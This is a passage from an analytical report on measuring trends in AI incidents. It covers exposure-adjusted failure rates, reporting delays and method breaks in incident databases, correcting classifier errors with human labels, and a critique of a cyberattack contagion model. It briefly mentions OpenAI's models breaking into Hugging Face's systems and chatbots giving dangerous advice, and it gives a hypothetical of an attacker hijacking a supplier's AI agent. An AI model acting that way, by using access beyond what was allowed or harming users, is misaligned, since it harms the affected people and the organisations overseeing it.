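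2. They assumed that 0.15% of these people have a relevant conversation each week. The figure comes from OpenAI, which published it for ChatGPT in October 2025. It gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They assumed that the chatbot responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These shares are based on OpenAI's tests of successive models. They give about 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

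Failures rose about 1.7 times while conversations tripled, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%.

That fall comes from the third step. The researchers calculated failures by multiplying conversations by OpenAI's failure rates, and the number of users only affects how much weight each month gets. The result depends on whether OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations, both with its own models and with other companies' models. ChatGPT's share of users also fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years, so any error from applying OpenAI's rates to other chatbots grew.

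Annual totals can also hide a reversal within the year. Under these assumptions, the failure rate fell by a factor of 7.5 between July and October 2025, while ChatGPT's user numbers grew less than threefold over the whole year. So there must have been far fewer failures per week in December than in July, even though the total was higher for 2025 than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

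### How certain are these trends?

The researchers sort each pair of trends into one of four categories:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

Both cases come out as "mitigating", which is compatible with a growing number of people being harmed.

To allow for errors, the analyst gives each estimate an *uncertainty factor*. A factor of 2 means there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate, so an estimate of 2.4 million failures has a range of 1.2 to 4.8 million. A program then draws many random sets of values from these ranges and classifies each set, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat.

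| | Factor for harm | Factor for exposure | Mitigating | Unclassifiable | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 1.1 | 1.5 | 91% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| Chatbots | 2 | 1.5 | 58.6% | 31.6% | 9.8% |

The percentages start as shares of the draws, but when the draws differ on the direction of a trend, the program moves some of the weight to "unclassifiable". Before this adjustment, about 82% of the chatbot draws and 95% of the self-driving car draws count as "mitigating".

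The factors are rough judgements, and they are questionable. A factor of 1.1 allows for an error of only about 10% in each year's crash reports, and the rule change could easily have removed a larger share. In the chatbot case, the program draws failures and conversations independently, even though the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out, but an error in OpenAI's failure rates would not cancel out.

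Mengesha and colleagues could not classify three other cases:

- **AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies.** In Verizon's survey, breaches at large companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the financial sector as a whole rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations supplied data. No source counts the attacks, including those that failed.
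- **Wrongful arrests after a false face-recognition match.** AIID's entries suggest six cases in 2022 and 15–71 in 2024, but the American Civil Liberties Union documented two in each of those years. There is no systematic record of how often state and local police run face searches.
- **Deepfake investment scams.** Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Nobody knows how many people the scammers tried to deceive.

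### Do stable biases cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods with the same method. To see when this holds, let *E* be exposure, *h* harm per unit of exposure and *p* the chance of being recorded. The recorded count is *C* = *E* × *h* × *p*, so the change between two periods is:

C₂ / C₁ = (E₂ / E₁) × (h₂ / h₁) × (p₂ / p₁)

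If *p* is the same in both periods, the last term equals 1, whether the database records 90% of incidents or 1%. Dividing the growth in the count by the growth in exposure then gives the true change in harm per use. A stable error in exposure also cancels out, so a mileage estimate that is always 30% too low still gives the right growth rate.

But if *p* rises from 10% to 15%, the last term is 1.5, and harm per use appears to rise by half even though it has not changed.

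The overall chance of recording can change even when it is stable for every type of incident. Take the invented rates from the previous section, which recorded 89% of fatal crashes and 1% of biased credit models:

| | True number, year 1 | True number, year 2 | Recorded, year 1 | Recorded, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | 200 | 100 | 178 | 89 |
| Biased credit models | 1,000 | 8,000 | 10 | 80 |
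| Total | 1,200 | 8,100 | 188 | 169 |

The recorded total falls by 10% while the true total rises almost sevenfold. Each row on its own shows the right trend. This is a strong reason to ask a narrow SORT question instead of plotting every AI incident on one line.

### Why the chance of recording changes

Using the same method each year controls only what the analyst does. Journalists, companies and lawmakers can still change how many incidents become public.

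One widely reported incident can lead people to look for others. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, AI developers quickly found similar incidents that no one had previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). By late September, companies were investigating "tens of thousands" of security incidents, according to *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (Common Dreams, 2026). Many may be harmless, but if 1% of 20,000 entered AIID, those 200 incidents would equal about four months of its usual additions. A chart by date of entry would show a surge in late 2026, although some of the incidents happened earlier.

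New laws can raise or lower the count. NHTSA's amendment reduced the number of crashes that companies must report, while New York's law could add incidents from January 2027 if the authorities publish them. A law may also affect the count less than its subject suggests. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

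Counts are easier to compare over time if regulators keep some reporting rules fixed. Under one NHTSA rule, a crash counts if the automated system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. The agency received suggestions to change this rule but kept it, partly because a significant change could make new reports difficult to compare with old ones.

AIID's counts also depend on how much time its few editors have and where they look, as the cluster of incidents from Kosovo showed. The database added 108 incident numbers between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton, and 148 between May and July. This 37% increase could reflect more editing rather than more incidents.

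### Which month does an incident belong to?

An incident has at least three dates: when the harm happened, when someone published a report, and when the database added it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in May, the victim's family sues in September, and an editor adds the case in November. A chart could reasonably place the case in any of these months, but only the May date helps show whether the chatbot was becoming more dangerous.

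The median delay in the combined databases was 117 days, and Atherton's batch of 108 included an incident from 2020. Dates can also be wrong. In April 2026, the OECD's AIM already had an entry about Anthropic's settlement over pirated books that listed the date of the event as 2 December 2026. A program may have read 12 February as 2 December.

The counts for past years keep growing because incidents are added late. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which charts AIID's figures, warns that its numbers may differ from the latest ones for this reason. If someone takes last year's total from an old chart and this year's from the live database, the two totals will be at different stages of completeness.

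Within one database, the latest months are the least complete. Suppose exactly 100 incidents happen every month. The database adds 40 in the same month, 30 in the next, 20 in the month after that and the last 10 a month later. At the end of June, it shows:

| Month | True number | Recorded so far |
|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 100 |
| April | 100 | 90 |
| May | 100 | 70 |
| June | 100 | 40 |

The count appears to have fallen by 60% in three months. If the delays are constant, an analyst can correct for them by dividing each figure by the share that normally arrives in time, so June becomes 40 / 0.4 = 100. But if the editors fall behind, the correction fails and the backlog looks like a fall in harm.

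A simpler solution is to leave out the latest months. When the search program that Mengesha and colleagues built sets the periods automatically, it leaves out the last three months. That is probably too short for self-driving cars, because AIID's incidents involving them had an average reporting delay of 170 days. Another option is to compare years at the same age, for example what the database held about 2024 in January 2025 with what it held about 2025 in January 2026. This requires saved copies of the database.

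### The break in AIM's series

AIM changed its method in November 2024, which makes comparisons across that date unreliable. The older method, described on the OECD's *Event Registry data* page, searched single sentences for two named entities, such as Tesla and Autopilot, and a trained model judged whether the sentence described an AI incident involving them. The current method works on whole events and articles, so a story that names no company, or spreads the facts over several sentences, should now be more likely to be included.

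The definition changed too. The old one covered "unexpected or unintended" events that led to harm, potential harm or "deviations from expected performance", so a robot that stopped working without hurting anyone could count. The current definition requires actual or plausible harm. It covers the use of AI as well as its malfunction, so deliberate fraud with a deepfake fits more clearly.

These changes work in opposite directions, so a smooth line across November 2024 doesn't show that the methods are equivalent. Suppose 100 events a month meet the current definition, both before and after the switch. The old method found 60 of them, plus 30 that met only the old definition, for a total of 90. The new method finds 90 of the 100, so the chart shows no break.

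The OECD is now relabelling the older entries with the new method. In this example, relabelling would remove the 30 events that no longer qualify but wouldn't add the 40 that the old method missed, because they were never in the database. The monthly count would then jump from 60 to 90 at the date of the switch, a 50% increase, even if the number of real events stayed the same. To avoid this, the OECD would have to run the new method on all the old AI news, including the events that the old method rejected. Its methodology page mentions relabelling only the incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected.

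Running both methods on the same few months of news would show how large the break is. Published accuracy scores can't show this, because the old classifier had a precision of 89% and a recall of 90% on a test set of sentences, but the new one has no comparable figures.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker can avoid this problem more easily when it changes models, because AIID's editors, not the tracker, decide which incidents are included. It plans to relabel all of AIID's reports with its new model and prompt, so its labels will then be consistent over time.

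### Two published trends

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME, based on AIID data, that reports of AI-related incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

The rising count is good evidence that AIID recorded more incidents, but weak evidence that AI became more dangerous. Two years of 50% growth multiply a count by 2.25. If AIID's coverage had risen from 4% to 9% of incidents, that alone would produce the whole increase. When coverage is this low, a change of a few percentage points has a large effect on the trend.

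Exposure also grew quickly. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled during 2024, so a 50% rise in chatbot incidents that year would have meant fewer recorded incidents per user. But AIID also covers cars, face recognition and many other uses of AI, and no single measure of exposure works for all of them.

The 2025 figure is harder to interpret. Incidents passed the 2024 total in ten months, which implies growth of at least 20% over the full year. Growth may not have slowed from 50%, because 20% is a lower bound and editors were still adding incidents from 2025 after the article appeared.

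In contrast to the first claim, AIM's front page said at the end of June 2026 that AI incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had "gone down as a share of all AI news". In a January conference talk, the OECD (2026) had described the share as stable while the number of reported incidents rose.

Dividing by all AI news is a reasonable adjustment for growing interest in AI, but it doesn't measure exposure. Suppose AIM finds 30 incidents among 1,000 AI-related events in one month. A year later it finds 60 in a month, but a boom in stories about investment and new products has raised the total to 3,000 events. The share has fallen from 3% to 2% even though the number of reported incidents has doubled. The OECD's statement is therefore compatible with AI becoming safer, more dangerous or neither.

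The same applies to individual types of incident. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage is growing for some, shrinking for others, and fluctuates for the rest. If privacy stories rose from 20 out of 100 to 30 out of 200, their share would fall from 20% to 15% even though their number grew by half. As its title indicates, the paper measures trends in what the media report.

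AIM's growth is ambiguous in the same way. It added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Its combined total of incidents and hazards grew by about 21 entries a day between the end of June and 12 November 2026, and by about 30 a day over the next three weeks. The 2025 figure may exclude hazards, and relabelling older entries could also change the total. Nobody can infer a trend in harm from the increase without knowing how much of it came from each source.

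## How far do classification errors distort a trend, and can human checks correct it?

Even if journalists reported AI failures in exactly the same way every year, a program's mistakes could create a trend. Its count combines the incidents it finds with the irrelevant items it wrongly accepts:

recorded count = recall × true incidents + false-positive rate × irrelevant items

The second part grows with the amount of AI news, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

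### A rise from nothing

In the RiskNet test by Zhang and colleagues, recall was 76.2% and the false-positive rate was 0.885% (16 of 1,807 articles). This example applies those rates to a hypothetical month of news with 1,000 AI-related items, ten of which each report a different incident. That proportion is similar to the share of AI-related events that the OECD keeps in AIM.

| | News items | True incidents | Correct entries | False entries | Recorded count |
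|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000 | 10 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| News doubles | 2,000 | 10 | 7.6 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| Incidents double | 1,000 | 20 | 15.2 | 8.7 | 23.9 |
| Both double | 2,000 | 20 | 15.2 | 17.5 | 32.8 |

The count rises by 54% when the amount of news doubles but the number of incidents stays the same, and by 46% when the number of incidents doubles. Someone who saw only the totals would therefore think the month with more news was more dangerous than the month with more incidents.

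Dividing by the amount of AI news doesn't remove the error. In the second row, the true share of incidents falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the recorded share falls only from 1.6% to 1.3%.

The distortion is much smaller when incidents are common in the source. In RiskNet's test, almost a tenth of the articles were event-level reports, and doubling the irrelevant articles would have raised the model's count from 163 to 179, or about 10%.

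### Working backwards to the true number

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and explained how to adjust it. Applied to incidents, their correction is:

true incidents = (recorded count − false-positive rate × all items) / (recall − false-positive rate)

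For the first month, this gives (16.4 − 8.9) / (0.762 − 0.009) = 10. For the month in which only the news doubled, it gives (25.2 − 17.7) / 0.753 = 10, so the false rise disappears.

The correction works perfectly here because the example assumes that the error rates are known. In practice they are estimated from a labelled sample, and with only 16 false positives, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.4%. The 16.4 recorded entries would imply about 15 incidents at the low end of that interval and about three at the high end. Uncertainty about recall matters much less, moving the estimate only between about nine and 11.

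Collecting more news narrows the margin of error only slightly when the classifier's error rates are themselves estimates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the margin that accounts for this uncertainty. For a year with 12,000 items and 120 true incidents, the formula gives 120 ± 36 if the error rates are known exactly and 120 ± 78 if they are estimated from a test the size of RiskNet's. Even with unlimited news, the second margin would shrink only to the equivalent of ±69 on 120 incidents.

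Real corrections can be just as uncertain. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 5.3% of pregnant participants in a survey tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could have been near zero or above 5.3%. The false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, show similar uncertainty in a Spanish COVID-19 survey in which about 5% tested positive. The true rate would be 6.1% if the test never gave a false positive, but 1.9% at the highest false-positive rate in its published range.

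Corrections based on very small samples can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one correction relied on three labelled examples of a category, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Comparisons are even less certain, because both sides have errors. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two experimental conditions. Correction reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so even its direction was unclear.

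### When the error rates change

The correction also assumes that error rates measured in one year apply to the next. Suppose the true number of incidents stays at ten in 1,000 items, but a change in how journalists write about AI raises the program's false-positive rate from 0.885% to 1.2%. The recorded count rises from 16.4 to 19.5, or 19%. An analyst who corrects both years with the old rate gets 10 incidents and then 14, a rise of 41%, so the correction more than doubles the error in the trend.

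Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when comparing two AI models on exam questions, with another model grading the answers. On biology questions, the grader was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. A classifier's error rates could also differ between two years of news, so each year needs its own labelled sample.

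### Subtracting the average error

If people have to label a sample from each year anyway, they can use it to correct that year's count directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how. The program labels everything, people label a random sample, and the analyst subtracts the program's average error in the sample from its result for the whole archive:

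estimated true share = share flagged in the archive − (share flagged in the sample − true share in the sample)

In symbols, let *f* be 1 if the program flags an item and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* be the human label for the same item. With *N* items in the archive and *n* in the sample, the estimate is:

(1/*N*) Σ *f* − (1/*n*) Σ (*f* − *Y*)

Suppose a year's archive has 12,000 items and the program flags 197 as incidents. People check a random 2,000 of the 12,000 and find 20 incidents, but the program flagged 33 items in that sample. It flagged 13 more items than there were incidents, which scales to 78 across all 12,000, so the corrected count is 197 − 78 = 119.

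This method doesn't require separate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate, or require either to stay the same from year to year. But if the 33 flagged items included 15 of the 20 incidents, the margin of error is about ±51. Scaling up the 20 incidents without using the program gives 120 ± 48. The program doesn't make the estimate any more precise because it makes about 11 mistakes per 1,000 items, which contain only ten incidents.

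A refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to the program's labels when they aren't informative. However, *No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that researchers then have to use the same few human labels to estimate both the answer and the quality of the program. According to *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), there is no formula for predicting whether such a correction will be better than collecting more expert labels.

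### Choosing which items to check

People can get much more out of the same 2,000 checks by choosing the items differently. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method called design-based supervised learning (DSL). It allows people to check some kinds of item more often than others, as long as every item has a known chance of selection that is greater than zero. In its simplest form, each checked item gets the value:

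program's label + (human label − program's label) / chance of being checked

Unchecked items keep the program's label. The full method also trains a second model to predict the human labels from the program's output and other information.

In the example, people could check all 197 flagged items and a random 1,803 of the 11,803 rejected ones:

| Group | Items | Checked | Real incidents found | Estimated total |
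|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 197 | 197 | 91 | 91 |
| Rejected | 11,803 | 1,803 | 4 | 26 |
| All | 12,000 | 2,000 | 95 | 117 |

Each missed incident in the sample represents about 6.5 among the rejected items. The margin is now about ±24, half as wide as before, although it is rough because it is based on four missed incidents. Checking every flagged item also removes all the false entries, so a change in the false-positive rate no longer affects the trend.

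Human checks have to include rejected items to measure how many incidents the classifier missed, even though most of those items are irrelevant. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that flagged nothing in a batch of AI agent conversations in which human review confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction gave an estimate of zero or less because the checker had flagged nothing.

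The sample should also cover each year, language and major topic separately. Suppose a program finds 80% of incidents reported in English and 60% of those reported in Chinese. In a year with 100 of each, it finds 140. If the next year has 50 in English and 150 in Chinese, it finds 130, which is 7% fewer, although the total is still 200. Correcting both years with the average recall of 70% leaves the same 7% fall. Correcting each language separately gives the correct total of 200 in both years.

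### Does the choice of model change the conclusion?

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a language model for labelling as "an implicit choice of a particular error profile". No one has yet published a test of how much this choice changes a trend in AI incidents, but researchers in other fields have found large effects.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, repeated analyses of three datasets using labels from different models. In one dataset, people had marked tweets by US legislators as civil or uncivil. By the human labels, Republicans' tweets were slightly less uncivil than Democrats'. By the labels from all ten combinations of language model and prompt, including some with GPT-5.5 models, Republicans' tweets were more uncivil, and in eight the difference was statistically significant.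 An older, smaller model that the researchers had trained on human labels gave the correct direction. In the other two datasets, the best models came close to the human result.

DSL brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the result from the full set of human labels, but made the estimates less precise. When people labelled 10% of the tweets, the corrected interval was 0.46 wide with the worst model and 0.30 with the best, compared with 0.25 for the human labels alone. Combining three open-weight models, which anyone can download, narrowed the interval to about the same width as with human labels alone. As in the incident example, the language models added little or nothing to a random sample of human labels.

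Models disagree even on tasks that seem well defined. For *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score the same 1,946 earnings call transcripts on 13 measures. The average rank correlation between models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment, but only 0.23 when the models had to count specific details such as names, dates and amounts of money. Restricting the comparison to answers that both models were confident about didn't improve agreement. The seven were low-cost models available in November 2025. Newer frontier models disagreed less, but still substantially.

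*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), an older study but the largest test, used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the results. Even the best models led to the wrong statistical conclusion about 31% of the time, though the best was GPT-4o and current models may do better. Choosing a convenient combination of model and prompt could make a nonexistent difference look significant in 94% of cases. Prompt style had little effect on the overall error rate, but the freedom to try several prompts and report one makes this kind of selection easy.

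Baumann and colleagues also found that using 100 human labels alone kept false discoveries to around 10%, compared with 30–38% when they combined human and model labels without correction. Corrections such as DSL also reduced false discoveries, but missed many more real differences. Using them in an incident database would therefore produce fewer false alarms, but a real rise might go undetected until it was large.

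Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) are more optimistic about the models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 models with three human coders on texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and the models tended to disagree on the same texts as people did. Clearer instructions improved agreement among models and among people. These results suggest that vague definitions cause some of the differences between models, and that an editor could easily find borderline incidents to review by checking where models disagree.

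Agreement on individual texts doesn't guarantee a correct trend, because even a few mistakes can badly distort it if they fall mostly in one year. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### How many items do people need to check?

The number depends on how small a change they want to detect. A standard formula for comparing two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the sample needed in each year:

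*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For random samples from a large archive, it gives:

| Change between two years | From | To | Checks needed in each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents double as a share of news | 1% | 2% | 2,300 items |
| Incidents rise by half | 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 items |
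| Incidents rise by a fifth | 1% | 1.2% | 43,000 items |
| Precision falls | 90% | 80% | 200 flagged items |
| Recall falls | 76% | 66% | 320 real incidents |

Monitoring recall takes a lot of work because people have to find the real incidents first. If only one item in 100 describes an incident, finding 320 incidents takes about 32,000 random checks.

Checking every flagged item helps here too. In the 12,000-item archive, 2,000 random checks a year would be just about enough to detect a doubling, while the design that checks all the flagged items could detect a rise of about half. At two minutes per item, 2,000 checks would take about 67 hours. That is manageable for an organisation like the OECD, although AIM's archive is about 30 times as large and would need a bigger sample to reach the same precision.

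The MIT AI Incident Tracker's pilot used 10 incidents. If a team checked 10 each year, the formula implies that accuracy would have to fall from 90% to roughly 40% before they had a good chance of noticing. A perfect score on 10 incidents would be weak evidence of high accuracy, since a model that is right 74% of the time would get all 10 right about once in 20 attempts.

The pilot was more useful for its intended purpose, which was to choose a model and improve its prompt. The team picked one incident from each of seven risk categories and a second from each of the three most common. This gave the small sample some variety, but the incidents weren't chosen at random from the database, so their error rates are not a sound basis for correcting the tracker's totals.

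Rules of thumb that set the sample size as a percentage can also mislead. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts label 5–10% of a collection. For the 12,000-item archive, that is 600–1,200 items, and a random sample of that size would contain only six to 12 incidents.

### What to do when the model changes

Switching models partway through a series can create a jump, as AIM's change of method showed. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that, on average, a third of the variation in scores came from some models consistently scoring higher than others. That difference would look like a trend if the model changed between years.

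The safest solution is to run the new model on the whole archive, including the rejected items that AIM's relabelling appears to leave out. This requires saved copies of the original texts. The database should also keep the old model's labels so that users can see how much of a trend depends on the change of model.

Human labels remain useful after a switch to a new model because they describe the news items, not the model. If people have already checked 2,000 items from each year, an analyst can compare the new model's answers with those labels and calculate a new correction without anyone reading more items. This works only if the team has not also used those items to improve the prompt.

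Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend open-weight models partly because researchers can save an exact version, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts. Using the same version for every year keeps the classification method constant, but its accuracy may still vary between years. A model from 2024 may miss incidents involving kinds of AI agent that became common only later. A newer model may identify famous old incidents more easily because its training data included them. Both problems would affect the trend even if a single model labelled every year, so people still need to check a sample from each year.

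Reviewers' standards can also shift. All these corrections treat the human labels as correct, so if reviewers gradually become stricter, the corrected count will fall. Having reviewers relabel some items from earlier years, without seeing the old labels, would reveal this.

None of these checks can find an incident that nobody reported, so a change in press coverage can distort the count even if every classification error is corrected.

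## Can the database support estimates of how risk spreads?

Estimating how risk spreads requires a database that records how organisations are connected and which ones had incidents. It also requires evidence that an incident at one organisation changes the chance of an incident at another. Takko and colleagues tried to provide both with their graph of cyberattacks, using a formula simple enough to work through by hand.

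### A risk score for cyberattacks

Takko and colleagues first score each country and industry by its recent attacks:

r(t) = Σ e^(i − t)

Here *t* is the date of the calculation and *i* is the date of each past attack on an organisation in that country or industry, both in units of 30 days. An attack today adds 1 to the score, one from 30 days ago adds 0.37 and one from 90 days ago adds 0.05.

An organisation's score is the sum of four averages:

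organisation's risk = mean score of its countries + mean score of its industries + mean score of second-step countries + mean score of second-step industries

The second-step nodes are one link further away. A country and an industry are linked if any organisation in the graph belongs to both. The score does not use products or parent companies, although the graph contains them.

Suppose Larkfield Hospital is in the UK and the graph records three recent attacks: on a British bank 30 days ago, a French clinic 60 days ago and a French bank 90 days ago. The British bank links the UK to banking, and the French clinic links healthcare to France, so banking and France are Larkfield's second-step nodes. Now suppose the program had wrongly recorded Microsoft as the victim in the story about the British bank. The bank would still be in the graph because of a much older attack.

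| Part of Larkfield's score | Node | Correct victim | Wrong victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | UK | 0.368 | 0 |
| Industry | Healthcare | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Second-step country | France | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Second-step industry | Banking | 0.418 | 0.050 |
| Total | | 1.106 | 0.370 |

One mistake about another organisation cuts Larkfield's score by two thirds, because the attack on the bank counted towards both the UK and banking. It also raises the score of every other American software company from 0 to 0.74, twice Larkfield's new score. No score would have changed if the program had picked another British bank. Mixing up organisations in the same country and industry doesn't affect the scores, but a program that tends to pick famous technology companies will make mistakes that get both the country and the industry wrong.

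The paper's worked example doesn't quite follow the formula, because it divides each second-step score by the number of attacks, which turns a sum into an average. Only the sum grows with the number of reported attacks, so the choice affects what the score measures. The paper doesn't make clear whether the program used the sum or the average.

### How Takko and colleagues tested it

They tested whether an organisation's score was higher just before an attack than at other times. For each attack, they took the victim's four averages from the previous time step. For comparison, they took the same organisation's averages on a random day between the start of the dataset and the attack. This gave 11,028 observations, half from just before an attack and half from random days.

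They then trained a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, on a random 60% of the observations and tested it on the other 40%. It classified 69% of those correctly, with an F1 of 0.65. It identified 81% of the comparison days but only 57% of the attack days.

| Variable | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Country | −0.004 |
| Industry | 0.025 |
| Second-step countries | 0.039 |
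| Second-step industries | 0.007 |

Second-step countries had the largest coefficient, which Takko and colleagues suggest could mean that attacks on some countries set off chains of attacks elsewhere. But if the data were standardised, as the paper describes, a coefficient of 0.039 would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in a score increased the odds of an attack by only 4%, which is hard to reconcile with 69% accuracy. If the coefficients apply to the raw scores instead, their sizes can't be compared, because the four scores have different ranges.

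The published paper acknowledges that the score is not a probability and that half the test cases were attack days, which is far from realistic. The dataset covers about 1,580 days. For an organisation attacked once in that time, a classifier with these error rates would raise about 300 false alarms and have a 57% chance of flagging the attack.

### Could the date alone explain the result?

The choice of comparison days is a more serious problem. The following analysis is not from the paper.

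Every comparison day is earlier than the attack it is paired with, so comparison days cluster near the start of the dataset. Suppose attacks were spread evenly over the 52 months. A rule that ignored the graph and labelled every day in the first 19 months "no attack" and every later day "attack" would correctly label about 74% of comparison days and 63% of attack days. Its overall accuracy would be 68%, almost the same as the risk score's. If attacks had risen steadily from zero, the best rule of this kind would reach 75%.

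The classifier had no access to the date, but the scores could have revealed it. They add up recent attacks, and monthly reported attacks were rising. They also start near zero in January 2017, because the dataset has no earlier attacks. If attacks were evenly spread, 22% of comparison days would fall in the first three months, compared with 6% of attack days.

Second-step scores are especially likely to act as a proxy for the date. Organisations in a large industry such as healthcare have been attacked in many countries, so a hospital's second-step countries cover much of the world. Their average score mostly reflects how many attacks Passeri's website recorded recently, wherever they happened. That may be why this variable had the largest coefficient, even if attacks in one country did not lead to attacks in another.

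Growth in reporting could therefore account for much of the 69%. The exact share is unknown because monthly counts also fluctuated and the scores predict the date only imperfectly. Someone with the original data could find out by training a second classifier on the date alone.

Other choices make the test easier too:

- **Attacks can predict themselves.** Because the graph has one triple for each day of a long attack, the victim's scores on the second day already include the first.
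- **The split was random.** The classifier trained on days from the same months it was tested on. With only four variables it was unlikely to memorise individual cases, but it never had to predict a later period in which reporting had changed.
- **The 30-day unit came from the same data.** Takko and colleagues chose it after trying other values.
- **People supplied many of the links.** Passeri's hand-made country and industry labels feed directly into the score.

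The test also compares each organisation only with itself at an earlier date, so it can't show whether the score identifies the organisations most at risk, which an insurer would need to know.

Four of the six authors received research funding from Cyberwatch Finland, and the other two are founders of the company. The paper discloses this and describes the score as a way to evaluate the framework, not to measure real risk.

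### Contagion, common cause or news coverage?

Even a perfect prediction would not explain why incidents cluster. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends, Joey and Ian, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have copied Joey. They may have become friends because they both enjoy taking risks. Or the bridge may be collapsing, and jumping is safer than staying.

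If Ian copied Joey, then stopping Joey would also help Ian. In the other cases it would make no difference. The same question separates the explanations for a cluster of AI incidents:

| Explanation | Example | Would preventing the first incident prevent the second? |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | An attacker takes over a supplier's AI agent and uses it to enter a customer's systems | Yes |
| Common cause | Two companies' chatbots give dangerous advice because they run on the same model | No |
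| Similar organisations | Fraudsters target two banks with cloned voices because both approve transfers by phone | No |
| News attention | A report about one wrongful arrest leads a journalist to uncover an older one | No, but the second might never have been reported |

Shalizi and Thomas prove that contagion can't in general be separated from similarity if some unrecorded trait affects both who is connected and what happens to them. To separate the two, researchers need either a record of the relevant traits or strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes similarity and shared surroundings as problems in nearly all studies of social networks. Companies that buy the same AI product probably resemble each other in size, industry and appetite for new technology.

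If suppliers' failures predicted customers' failures but not the reverse, that wouldn't prove that risk spreads from suppliers to customers. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence between its members and still found this kind of asymmetry, because the people at each end of the links differed systematically. In an AI database, large suppliers might attract news coverage sooner than their smaller customers, which could produce the same asymmetry.

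Cyberattack data shows how much a common cause can matter. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* analyses the attacks on Passeri's website with a Hawkes model, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The paper adds another influence, the publication of software flaws that many attackers can exploit:

attack rate = background rate + effect of past attacks + effect of published flaws

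Without the last term, the model treats every cluster as attacks triggering other attacks. Including a well-chosen list of flaws nearly halved the estimated contagion.

A simulation in the same paper shows how this happens. Each simulated attack directly triggered 0.71 further attacks on average, so one attack led to about 3.4 in total, including itself. A model that included outside events estimated the average at 0.69, but one that left them out estimated 1.04, which would mean that attacks multiply without limit. The researchers deliberately gave outside events a large role, so the error would often be smaller.

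Duplicate records can also create false contagion. A Hawkes model would count AIM's second entry for the seven OpenAI lawsuits as a new event that occurred soon after the first.

### What could spread between AI systems?

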